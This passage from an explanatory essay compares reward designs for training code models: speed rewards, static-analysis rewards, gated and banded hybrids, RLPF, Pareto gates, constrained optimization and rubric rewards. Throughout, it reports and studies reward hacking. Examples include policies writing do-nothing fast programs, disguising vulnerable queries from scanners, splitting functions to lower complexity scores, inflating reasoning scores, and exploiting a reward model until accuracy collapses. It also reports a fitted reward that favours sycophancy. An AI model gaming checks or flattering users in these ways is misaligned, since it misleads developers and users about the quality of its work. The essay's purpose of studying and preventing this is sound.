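| Passing the original and added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Passing, plus more for a shorter running time | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
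| A correctness reward and a speed reward, added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A single reward for passing and being fast enough | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Rewarding speed alone destroyed the model's ability to write correct programs, presumably because a program that does nothing useful can finish very quickly. Adding separate rewards together causes a milder version of this problem, since a fast but wrong program still gets part of the total. The last reward is given only to programs that pass the tests and rank in roughly the fastest 30%, so speed can't make up for a wrong result.

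On this model, the last reward gained a lot of speed with almost no loss of correctness. The results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model are less favorable. Chambon and colleagues describe a small improvement in correctness over training on the original tests. Compared with training on the added tests, however, the share of correct programs fell from 60.0% to 55.7%, while the share that were both correct and in the fastest 50% rose from 28.7% to 39.6%. Another reward, which ranked correct but slow programs between wrong ones and fast ones, achieved 59.3% and 37.6% on those two measures.

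A developer therefore has to decide whether gaining another 2 points of fast, correct programs is worth losing nearly 4 points of correct ones. The answer is different for a trading system and a script that runs once a month. Every quantity is objective, but how much each should count can't be measured. Someone still has to choose the threshold for "fast enough", and that choice expresses a preference even if no rater compares two programs.

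### Rewards from static analysis

Security is a promising area for replacing raters with a tool, because developers overlook many vulnerabilities. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) introduces REAL, a reinforcement learning framework that rewards programs for passing functional tests and for passing an analysis that looks for vulnerabilities. The functional tests are essential because an empty program would pass the vulnerability analysis. REAL needs no human-written reference solutions.

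REAL's detectors rely on approximate rules and don't cover every type of weakness in the CWE, a standard catalogue of software flaws. A policy gets no extra reward for avoiding a flaw the detectors can't find. It could also learn to write a risky operation in a form they don't recognise, for example by assembling a database query in a separate function. The scan would find no flaw, but the program would be as open to attack as before.

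Other security rewards depend on human judgment at an earlier stage. Masud and colleagues describe vulnerability detectors that earn reward by matching labelled examples. The calculation is automatic, but any mistakes in the labels carry over into the reward.

Metrics of maintainability are easier still to satisfy without improving the code. The documented `second_largest` has a cyclomatic complexity of 6. We can move its conditions into two new functions:

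```python
def beats(x, best):
    return best is None or x > best

def update(first, second, x):
    if beats(x, first):
        return x, first
    if beats(x, second):
        return first, x
    return first, second
```

The original function is now a short loop that calls `update`, and no function has a complexity above 3. Some reviewers would find this version tidier and others would find it harder to follow, but the metric improves either way. The function still has the bug and returns 5 for `[5, 5, 3]`. The warning for missing documentation is even easier to remove. Adding the docstring `"""Second largest."""` is enough, although it adds no information beyond the function's name.

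Low complexity and complete documentation may well correlate with maintainable code when programmers aren't trying to improve the scores. But a policy trained on those scores can learn the easiest way to raise them, and splitting a function is much easier than finding a better design.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers can judge some of what these metrics miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

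The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated these rejections as noise in the review process and divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% received a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the merge scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

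Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had accepted bad work. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5's patches had more of these quality problems than those of the recent Claude models. METR also found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this trend largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

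The maintainers rarely accepted a patch that had failed the tests. METR had them review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where an acceptable patch had failed. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on the problems that were hardest for models. A patch could also fix the issue but fail an unfair test, and still be too untidy to merge.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. They had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR also thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally expect in a patch. We also can't tell from the study whether training on tests caused the quality problems, because it didn't compare models trained with different rewards.

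METR's earlier study, with the 18 open-source tasks, did count missing tests and documentation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts, but when METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed the tests, none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four patches, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to complete a typical task from the start.

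A verifier could be extended to catch several of these faults, since tools can check formatting and types and measure how much of the code the tests run. But no such tool can determine whether the documentation helps a reader or whether the code will be awkward to change next year. METR leaves open how well LLM judges could reward qualities like these.

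## How can checks and learned preferences be combined in one reward?

A hybrid reward uses a verifier to check correctness and a learned preference score to rate qualities that tests can't measure, such as how helpful the documentation is. Developers have combined the two in several ways, which differ mainly in how much reward a failing program can get for being well presented.

Suppose the policy writes four programs for the same request. Each has a test result, 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and a learned preference score between 0 and 1:

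| Program | Tests | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct but plain | 1 | 0.3 |
| B: correct and well presented | 1 | 0.7 |
| C: wrong but well presented | 0 | 0.9 |
| D: wrong and badly presented | 0 | 0.2 |

### Adding the two scores

The simplest hybrid reward is a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.3 on the tests and 0.7 on the preference score, the wrong program C scores 0.63 and the correct program A scores 0.51. GRPO would then make C more probable. If $w$ is the weight on the tests, A beats C when

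$$w + 0.3(1-w) > 0.9(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ must exceed 0.375. That threshold applies only to these four programs. In another group, a failing program might have a preference score of 1 and a passing one a score of 0, and the weight would then have to exceed 0.5.

A weight above 0.5 is enough as long as the preference score stays between 0 and 1. Raw reward-model scores have no such limits, so a developer has to rescale them first. Masud and colleagues found that fixed weights are common in reinforcement learning for software tasks, but that papers rarely report rescaling. They warn that a score that varies between outputs can dominate a test result that seldom changes.

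Even when every passing program outscores every failing one, the learned score still affects what the policy learns from its failures. If we add the two scores, the four programs get 1.3, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.2. The correct programs score highest, but C earns 0.7 more than D even though it is no closer to passing. On a problem the policy can't yet solve, better presentation may be the easiest way to raise the reward.

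### Counting the preference only when the tests pass

A correctness gate removes that incentive. If the reward is

$$R = \text{tests} \times (1 + \text{preference})$$

the four programs get 1.3, 1.7, 0 and 0. The learned score now separates A from B but gives C nothing.

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this gate in GRPO and added a reward for following the required format. Their learned score rates the reasoning a model writes before its program, not the program itself. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a version with a subtle flaw, such as a factual error or a missing step. They trained the reward model on pairs of these versions with the Bradley-Terry loss. No rater compared the versions, so the labels are correct only if the Qwen model really made the reasoning better or worse when asked to.

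They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, whose average score over several programming benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training on tests and format, and 58.5% with the gated reasoning score added. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, its scores correspond to solving 39 of 166 problems after training without the gated score and 46 after training with it. A mathematics model also improved, from an average of 48.0% to 51.5%, though its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, stayed at 83.0%.

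Fan and colleagues compared the gate with simple addition over the first 500 training steps. They also tried a soft gate, which multiplies the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. The strict gate did best on LiveCodeBench and simple addition did worst. With addition, the average reasoning score rose almost to its maximum of 1 within 50 steps while benchmark performance stagnated. The reasoning score rose slowly with the strict gate, and performance kept improving.

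In this experiment, simple addition couldn't rank a failing program above a passing one in the same format, because passing was worth 1 and the reasoning score couldn't exceed 1. The ranking of programs therefore doesn't explain why simple addition failed. The policy more likely learned to write reasoning that scored well whether or not the program worked.

The gate helped even though the reward model wasn't very accurate. On 219 hand-checked pairs of reasoning written by a language model, the reward model picked the sound one 62.6% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. It did better on pairs from other benchmarks, reaching 88.6% on code. Even with the gate, the policy improved less when Fan and colleagues replaced their reward model with a general one from the Skywork family.

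### Separate bands for passing and failing outputs

A gate gives every failing output the same reward, which wastes information if the verifier often rejects correct answers. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, measured how often this happens in mathematics. They collected 750 answers to 250 problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, for example because the same answer can take many forms. They then compared several ways of checking them:

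| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict matching rules | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Rules that recognise equivalent forms | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Small language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The best set of rules accepted no wrong answers but rejected almost a third of the correct ones. Its overall accuracy of 83.7% implies that about a quarter of the answers it rejected were correct. With the lower threshold, the reward model accepted over 90% of the correct answers but also nearly half of the wrong ones. With the higher threshold, it accepted fewer correct answers than the best rules did and still accepted 18.1% of the wrong ones.

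Their method, HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization), uses the verifier to sort the rollouts into two groups and the reward model to rank them within each group. If $s$ is a rollout's position between the lowest reward-model score in its group (0) and the highest (1), the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer}\\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta s & \text{if the verifier accepts it}\end{cases}$$

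Rejected answers therefore receive rewards from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$, and accepted ones from $1-\beta$ to $1+\beta$. These ranges stay separate only if $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1. The definition allows both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be as large as 1, but Tao and colleagues used 0.05 or 0.1 for both in their main experiments.

The next table gives the rewards for the four programs, with their GRPO advantages in brackets. The bands use $\alpha=\beta=0.1$:

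| Reward | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.51 (−0.03) | 0.79 (1.14) | 0.63 (0.47) | 0.14 (−1.58) |
| Gate | 1.3 (0.72) | 1.7 (1.24) | 0 (−0.98) | 0 (−0.98) |
| Bands | 0.9 (0.78) | 1.1 (1.18) | 0.1 (−0.78) | −0.1 (−1.18) |

Narrow bands also partly protect correct programs to which the reward model gives low scores. Suppose three programs pass with preference scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a fourth fails. Under the gate, the third program's reward of 1.1 is below the group's average of 1.225, so training makes a correct program less probable. With bands of 0.1, the third program's reward of 0.9 is above the average of 0.75.

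Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 47.1% on two hard-to-verify test sets, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with reference answers. Afterwards it averaged:

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
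| Half of each | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO gained most when the training problems were easy to verify, so giving credit to correct answers that the verifier rejects can't be the main reason for its advantage. The "hard to verify" problems may also have been hard to solve. Tao and colleagues selected them by generating solutions and keeping problems where the rules rejected the answer, which would include problems that the model got wrong. For a second, weaker model trained on the easy-to-verify problems, HERO's lead over the verifier was only 2.3 points.

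They also tried weighted sums, giving the verifier a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. These scored between 60.2% and 61.4% on one of the hard-to-verify test sets, where HERO scored 73.2%. This may not be a fair test. The reward model's average score rose above 40 in one run, so unless the researchers rescaled the scores first, even a weight of 0.9 would have given the verifier's 0 or 1 little influence.

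The same run shows the danger of using the reward model alone. The average score it gave on the hard-to-verify problems rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150.

### When every rollout passes or every rollout fails

The gate and the bands differ most on problems that the policy can't solve. If C and D were the only two rollouts, the gate would give both zero and the policy would learn nothing from them. HERO would give them 0.1 and −0.1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages would be 1 and −1, the same as for one passing and one failing program under a tests-only reward. The learned score has only a minor influence in a mixed group, but it alone determines the advantages when every rollout fails. Narrower bands wouldn't reduce its influence on C and D, because with $\alpha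 = 0.01$ the advantages would still be 1 and −1.

Whether ranking rejected answers is useful depends on what the learned score measures. Tao and colleagues found that it helped more than ranking accepted ones. Their reward model was trained on mathematics solutions labelled by whether the final answer was correct, so a high score on a rejected answer is some evidence that the answer was close to correct or that the verifier was mistaken. A score learned from hurried raters of code could rank C above D because C is better presented, and training would then teach the policy to present wrong programs better.

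When every rollout passes, neither design protects against the learned score's biases. Suppose four correct programs have preference scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56. Under the gate, their rewards differ by no more than 0.06, but dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the differences come from a bias towards longer comments, training will reinforce longer comments as strongly as if the scores had been far apart. HERO's rescaling has the same effect because it always stretches the scores of the accepted answers across the whole band.

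These groups become more common as the policy improves. Fan and colleagues count the learning signal from them as a benefit, because tests alone would provide none. But this signal also gives the learned score more influence during training, as the tests find fewer mistakes. Without the division by the standard deviation, the four advantages would stay between −0.03 and 0.03, but the developer would again have to choose the scale of the learned score carefully.

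HERO also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a factor that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The factor is the same for every rollout in the group, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Tao and colleagues report that this weighting raised accuracy on one hard-to-verify test set from 69.4% to 73.2%. It can only have caused that gain if they applied it after the division or left the division out.

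### Using a measurement instead of a preference

Some of the qualities that tests ignore can be measured, and a developer can then use the same structure without a learned score. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, did this for speed. In their method, reinforcement learning from performance feedback, each task comes with a slow baseline program and a fast one written by an expert. If their running times are $T_b$ and $T_r$, and a correct program takes $T_c$, its main reward is the share of the gap it closes:

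$$\frac{T_b - T_c}{T_b - T_r}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

The program gets another 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for at least matching the expert. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a program that takes 4 seconds closes three-quarters of the gap and earns 0.91. Every correct program earns at least 0.15, however slow it is.

Failing programs receive lower rewards, depending on how far they get. The reward is −0.05 if there is no program to extract from the answer, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives the wrong output. A failing program therefore can't outscore a correct one, and groups without a correct program can still provide a learning signal.

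Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with this reward and several alternatives, then tested it on 306 new tasks:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Passing tests only | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% |
| RLPF without the steps for failing programs | 39.5% | 31.0% |
| RLPF without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 31.0% |

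The full reward did best, and most of its correct programs were faster than the baseline. But there was only one run for each reward, and some of the differences are hard to explain. Removing a bonus of just 0.10 for matching the expert lowered correctness by almost 15 points, to well below what the model achieved with tests only, though some of that drop is probably luck. On problems that both models solved in a separate benchmark, the trained model's programs were only 3.9% faster on average than the original model's.

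Giving failing programs graded rewards has the same weakness as rewarding the share of tests passed. A program that runs but prints nothing useful earns 0.10, while a nearly correct one with a missing bracket earns 0. If every rollout fails, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation enlarges that difference too.

### Avoiding a fixed exchange rate

A fast program is of little use if it gives wrong results, so it makes sense to put correctness first. With other pairs of qualities, neither comes first. In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) trained models to write test suites, where catching more bugs is better but every extra test takes time to run, review and maintain. They measured bug-catching by mutation score, the share of deliberately altered copies of a program that the tests detect.

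Their reward has a quality part, which is mostly the mutation score, and a bonus for conciseness. Only suites that pass a Pareto gate get the bonus. The gate excludes a suite if another rollout in its group is at least as good on quality, uses no more tests, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. If one suite scores 60% with three tests and another scores 60% with five, only the first can get the bonus. A third suite that scores 40% with two tests can also get it, because the other two use more tests.

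Huang and colleagues didn't have to decide how many percentage points of mutation score one test is worth. Their later analysis of 100 functions suggests that no single value would work for every function. For the median function, extra tests added little beyond the third, but this point ranged from one to fourteen tests and had no significant relationship with a function's length or complexity.

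On new functions, Huang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model reached a mutation score of 49.9% with an average of 2.60 tests, compared with 31.3% and 4.67 tests for the strongest earlier reinforcement-learning method. The gate doesn't explain the whole gain, because they also rewarded each test for the altered programs it was the first to detect. However, 68.8% of the new model's tests passed on the correct program, compared with 72.7% for the earlier method.

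A Pareto gate would be a poor way to combine tests with preferences, because it gives correctness no priority over preference. Among the four programs, B dominates A and D. But C has the highest preference score, so no program dominates it, and it would get the bonus even though it is wrong. Correctness would need to be enforced separately.

Constrained optimization provides that protection by setting a minimum for one objective and maximising the other:

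$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{preference}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{tests}] \ge c$$

This limits how often the policy fails but doesn't rule out failures. With $c = 0.9$ and no KL penalty, the best policy for the four programs writes B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. Its average preference score is 0.72, compared with 0.70 if it always wrote B.

A common way to enforce the limit is to penalize each failure and adjust the penalty during training. In this example the penalty settles at 0.2, C's advantage over B in preference. The reward is still a weighted sum at any moment, but the developer chooses an acceptable failure rate and the training procedure finds the weight.

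Meta's *The Perfect Blend* (2024) is an early example of constrained optimization in RLHF. Rule-based and language-model judges checked whether each output met the constraints for its task, and training favoured outputs that met them and also scored well with the reward model. Because the judges assessed individual outputs, the method works much like a gate. Masud and colleagues found that software projects mostly apply such constraints implicitly. AceCoder, for example, used test results to filter programs and to construct preference pairs for training a reward model.

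### Choosing the reward by type of prompt

A developer can also use a verifier on prompts with checkable answers and a reward model on the rest, so that no output needs a combined score. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues note that production systems such as DeepSeek-R1 often use both kinds of reward. To separate the effects of the reward and the prompts, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per run, with the same algorithm and settings. The verifier compared final answers with reference answers, and the reward model was a recent Skywork model.

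The table includes MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests and the score is adjusted for length:

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 44.1% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with verifier | 79.8% | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics with verifier, chat with reward model | 81.0% | 59.6% | 46.5% |
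| Mathematics and chat, both with reward model | 78.6% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Chat with reward model | 79.2% | 56.4% | 61.2% |

The third and fourth rows use the same prompts and differ only in how the mathematics answers are scored. Using the verifier instead of the reward model raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points, or 12 problems, and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5 points. On OlympiadBench, however, the model trained with the reward model did slightly better, at 44.3% against 42.5%.

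The verifier may not have caused the whole loss on AlpacaEval 2. In the mixed run, the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. This divisor affects how strongly chat answers influence the policy compared with mathematics answers. Choosing the reward by prompt keeps presentation from compensating for a wrong mathematics answer, but it still leaves a trade-off between the two kinds of prompt.

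Learned preferences do not always damage correctness. In the last row, training only on chat prompts, without any reference answers, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. The researchers suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness and good reasoning. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised MATH500 accuracy to 76.4%, which suggests that much of the gain came from bringing out abilities the base model already had. A model already trained extensively might gain less, or lose accuracy.

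The difference is clearer in programming. Models trained with a verifier scored 3.5 to 6.1 points higher on MBPP than those trained with the reward model, whether the training prompts were mathematics problems or general knowledge questions. Neither set contained many programming prompts, so we can't tell from this experiment how the two rewards would compare on code that the policy was trained to write.

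Yin, Fu and colleagues also applied the two rewards one after the other. Training with the verifier on mathematics first and then with the reward model on chat led to 83.2% on MATH500 and 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The reverse order led to 80.4% and 52.2%, which is worse on mathematics but better on AlpacaEval 2. Both sequences received twice as much training as the models in the table, so their scores can be compared fairly only with each other.

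### What each design guarantees

For a single prompt, the designs make different promises about passing and failing outputs:

| Design | Can a failing output earn more than a passing one? | If every rollout fails | If every rollout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes, unless the tests have enough weight | Learned score ranks them | Learned score ranks them |
| Gate (ReCode) | No | No ranking | Learned score ranks them |
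| Bands (HERO) | Not if $\alpha+\beta<1$ | Learned score ranks them | Learned score ranks them |
| Steps (RLPF) | No | Progress towards running ranks them | Speed ranks them |
| Pareto bonus for tests and preference | Yes, if the bonus outweighs the rest of the reward | The highest preference score earns the bonus | The highest preference score earns the bonus |
| Constraint on the failure rate | Yes, if the price of failure is low | Learned score ranks them | Learned score ranks them |
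| Reward chosen by prompt | No where there is a verifier; elsewhere nothing checks | No ranking where there is a verifier | No ranking where there is a verifier |

These guarantees cover only passing the tests, so a gate built on faulty tests can reward a wrong program and give a correct one nothing. For code with good tests, the gate is the safest way to add a learned score. If the policy fails so often that it gets little signal, HERO's ranking of failures may be worth trying, provided the developer has evidence that the learned score tracks progress towards a correct answer.

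Masud and colleagues give similar advice in a four-step guide for software rewards. A developer should first choose the most reliable check available, then add other signals only in ways that can't compensate for failing it. The third step is to give feedback at the finest level where it can be trusted. This may mean rewarding single lines when a compiler can check them, but only the finished program when nothing shorter can be tested. The last step is to choose benchmarks and measures that suit the kind of reward.

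They also propose a reporting standard. Where both a learned score and a reliable check are available, researchers should report how well the two agree and watch for cases where the reward rises but accuracy doesn't. Researchers should also report how much the results depend on the weights, and test each part of the reward by its effect on the final task.

Tao and colleagues give an example of the first measurement. For rollouts from one training step, they calculated how often the reward model scored a randomly chosen accepted answer above a randomly chosen rejected one for the same problem. The average was 79% and the median 92%, but for 13.7% of problems the figure was between 40% and 60%, close to chance. The learned score can therefore be no help on many prompts even when the average is high.

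Readability and helpful documentation have no reliable check to compare the score with. A score that agrees well with tests may still be a poor measure of these qualities. For example, a reward model could rank A and B above C and D every time and still prefer B to A only because B's comments are longer.

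## Can preferences be turned into explicit criteria?

When a reward model prefers one correct program to another, we can't tell from its score whether the documentation is clearer or the comments are just longer. One remedy is to replace "which is better?" with a rubric, a list of narrower criteria that are each judged separately. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect and correct, but someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts, and a policy can learn to satisfy a careless grader without meeting the criteria.

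Suppose a reviewer checks both versions of `second_largest` against four criteria, and the documentation of the longer version promises the second-largest distinct value:

| Criterion | Who or what can check it | Bare version | Documented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the right value for `[5, 5, 3]` | A test | Yes | No |
| Has documentation in the project's format | A linter, which checks code against style rules | No | Yes |
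| Makes no false claims about the code | A judge | Yes, because it makes no claims | No |
| Has variable names that show what they hold | A judge | No | Yes |

These answers still don't determine which version should get the higher reward. With equal weights, the two versions tie at two criteria each. If the developer decides that an answer with no claims shouldn't get credit for accuracy, the documented version wins two to one. The bare version wins with or without that credit only if correctness has more than twice the weight of each other criterion. Alternatively, the developer can apply the other three criteria only to programs that pass the correctness test.

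### Criteria that a program can check

The instructions that Zhong and colleagues added to programming problems in SWE-IF come from a catalogue of 30 criteria called VeriCode. They started with Ruff, a Python linter with more than 800 rules, and added some instructions about the text around the code. They removed overlapping rules and any that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without solving fewer problems. Experts among the researchers reviewed the rest. The catalogue has five categories:

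| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style and conventions | 9 | Keep every line within 79 characters |
| Logic and code patterns | 9 | Give each function at most four branches |
| Documentation and comments | 6 | Document the code in Google's format |
| Error handling | 4 | Use `OSError` rather than its aliases |
| Libraries | 2 | Use `pathlib` instead of `os.path` and `glob` |

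Each instruction has a verifier that returns pass or fail. If Ruff has a suitable rule, the verifier runs it. Otherwise it searches the text for a pattern or analyses the program's syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code. Many instructions have an adjustable setting, such as the maximum line length, so the 30 instructions can produce hundreds of different checks.

Asking for these qualities can make programs less correct. On practical programming tasks, models solved an average of 5.8% fewer problems when five instructions were added to the request. They solved 9.3% fewer when they first wrote a program and then revised it for one instruction at a time. A model that had solved 50% of the problems would therefore solve about 47% in the first case and 45% in the second. These figures come from prompting models rather than training them, but they suggest that a developer who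 rewards style should also keep rewarding programs for passing tests.

A linter can check that documentation has the right format, but not that it is true. The last two criteria in the review of `second_largest` still need a judge.

### Extracting criteria from written feedback

People who explain their preferences often mention the criteria themselves. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, use such comments to train a reward model. The name stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. They start from a public dataset with 40,821 prompts, two responses to each prompt, and comments by up to three annotators on each response. The method has four steps:

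1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, reads each comment and lists the principles it mentions, such as "code readability". For each principle, it quotes the supporting passage and records whether the response satisfies the principle fully, partly or not at all.
2. The researchers discard principles whose quotation doesn't match the comment. They also drop general statements about helpfulness, and the 13.8% of principles marked as partly satisfied, because annotators may mean different things by "partly".
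3. They keep a principle only if every other annotator of the response mentioned a similar one. This cuts 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after counting matching ones once.
4. They train Llama 3.3 70B to answer yes or no when given a prompt, a response and one principle.

Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the original comments. The majority agreed with both the principle and its yes-or-no label for 88.9% of them.

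For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a principle $p$, the reward is

$$r(x,y,p) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x,y,p) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x,y,p)$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, the reward is 2.2. A reward of zero means the two answers are equally likely, whereas Bradley-Terry scores have no such zero point.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues compared this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. They used two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test whether a reward model picks the correct response:

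| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained on one principle, helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% | 76.2% |
| Trained on many principles, tested with "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 70.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained on many principles, tested with a principle chosen for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% | 81.0% |

The model in the last row had an advantage because the researchers told it which principle suited each category of question. A Bradley-Terry model can't use that information. With the same principle for every question, the method kept about two-thirds of its lead on RM-Bench but only about a quarter on JudgeBench, and it lost its lead on coding. The coding scores differ by only a few problems, so they are weak evidence. On mathematics, the method did no better than Bradley-Terry on either benchmark.

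The largest gain was on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is presented more elaborately. Accuracy rose from 64.2% with Bradley-Terry to 80.5%, and was still 79.6% with the single principle. On the easy pairs, Bradley-Terry was slightly better. We would expect this pattern if naming a principle makes a reward model less susceptible to presentation.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B on rewards of this kind. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of general requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model. But they used a different reward model for this experiment, one that generates lengthy reasoning before its verdict, and that reasoning may explain part of the difference.

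### When a learned weight contradicts the rule

With a rubric of many criteria, a developer can set the weights by hand or estimate them from preferences. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tried the second approach with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the document into 329 rubric items, each covering a single behaviour, and kept 89 of them for their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's scores $\phi_k$ on these items:

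$$r_\beta(x,y) = \sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The researchers repeated the procedure for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the full constitution, ranked candidate responses by how well they followed it, and scored the same responses on the rubric items. The researchers then found the weights $\beta_k$ that best predicted the rankings, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model extended from pairs to longer lists.

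One item measures sycophancy. A single response isn't enough to score it, because praise may be deserved. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response and checks whether the model's verdict changes.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma. If two responses had the same scores on everything else, the more sycophantic one would get the higher reward. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, although all three models were given the same rule.

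The weight on sycophancy describes how it relates to the rankings after accounting for the other 88 items, some of which may overlap with it. A positive weight therefore doesn't prove that Gemma favoured sycophancy as such. But training uses the reward as fitted, so a positive weight would still encourage sycophancy.

Because the weight was visible, Gaebler and colleagues could correct it. They subtracted a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. They also subtracted an equal penalty for shifting a verdict away from what the user wants to hear, since a model could otherwise learn to contradict people. They then had each trained model rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. They also worked on arguments, although the training texts were only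 poems and mathematical solutions.

They also refitted the weights so that no desirable behaviour could receive a negative weight and no undesirable one could receive a positive weight. The rankings still determined the size of each weight. The researchers report similar results overall. The constraint prevents sycophancy from increasing the reward, but it allows a weight of zero, so a developer who wants to penalise sycophancy may still have to set a penalty.

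For software, the same problem could arise with security. Suppose a scanner identifies every vulnerability correctly, but the developer estimates the weights from raters who rarely notice vulnerabilities. The security item will get a weight near zero because it barely predicts the raters' choices. A constraint on the weight's sign wouldn't help, since it would still allow zero. Someone who knows how serious the flaws are has to set a minimum weight.

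A rubric can also limit which biases a reward learns. Researchers altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured stereotyped job recommendations for men and women. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the policies, while rubric-based rewards passed on very little. The rubric recorded whether gender changed the recommendation, but not which gender benefited. Similarly, a code rubric without an item for length can't reward length directly, though an item such as "thorough explanation" could reward it indirectly.

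In these experiments, the models learned by imitating the highest-scoring response from a fixed set. A policy trained by reinforcement learning produces new responses throughout training, so it has more opportunity to find weaknesses in the rubric or its grader.

### Why a scorer can select well but train badly

Software developers particularly want a model to judge whether a patch fixes the issue, because running tests can be slow and many tests are faulty. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer yes or no to this criterion after reading an agent's record of its work and the finished patch. The training labels came from tests rather than raters, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

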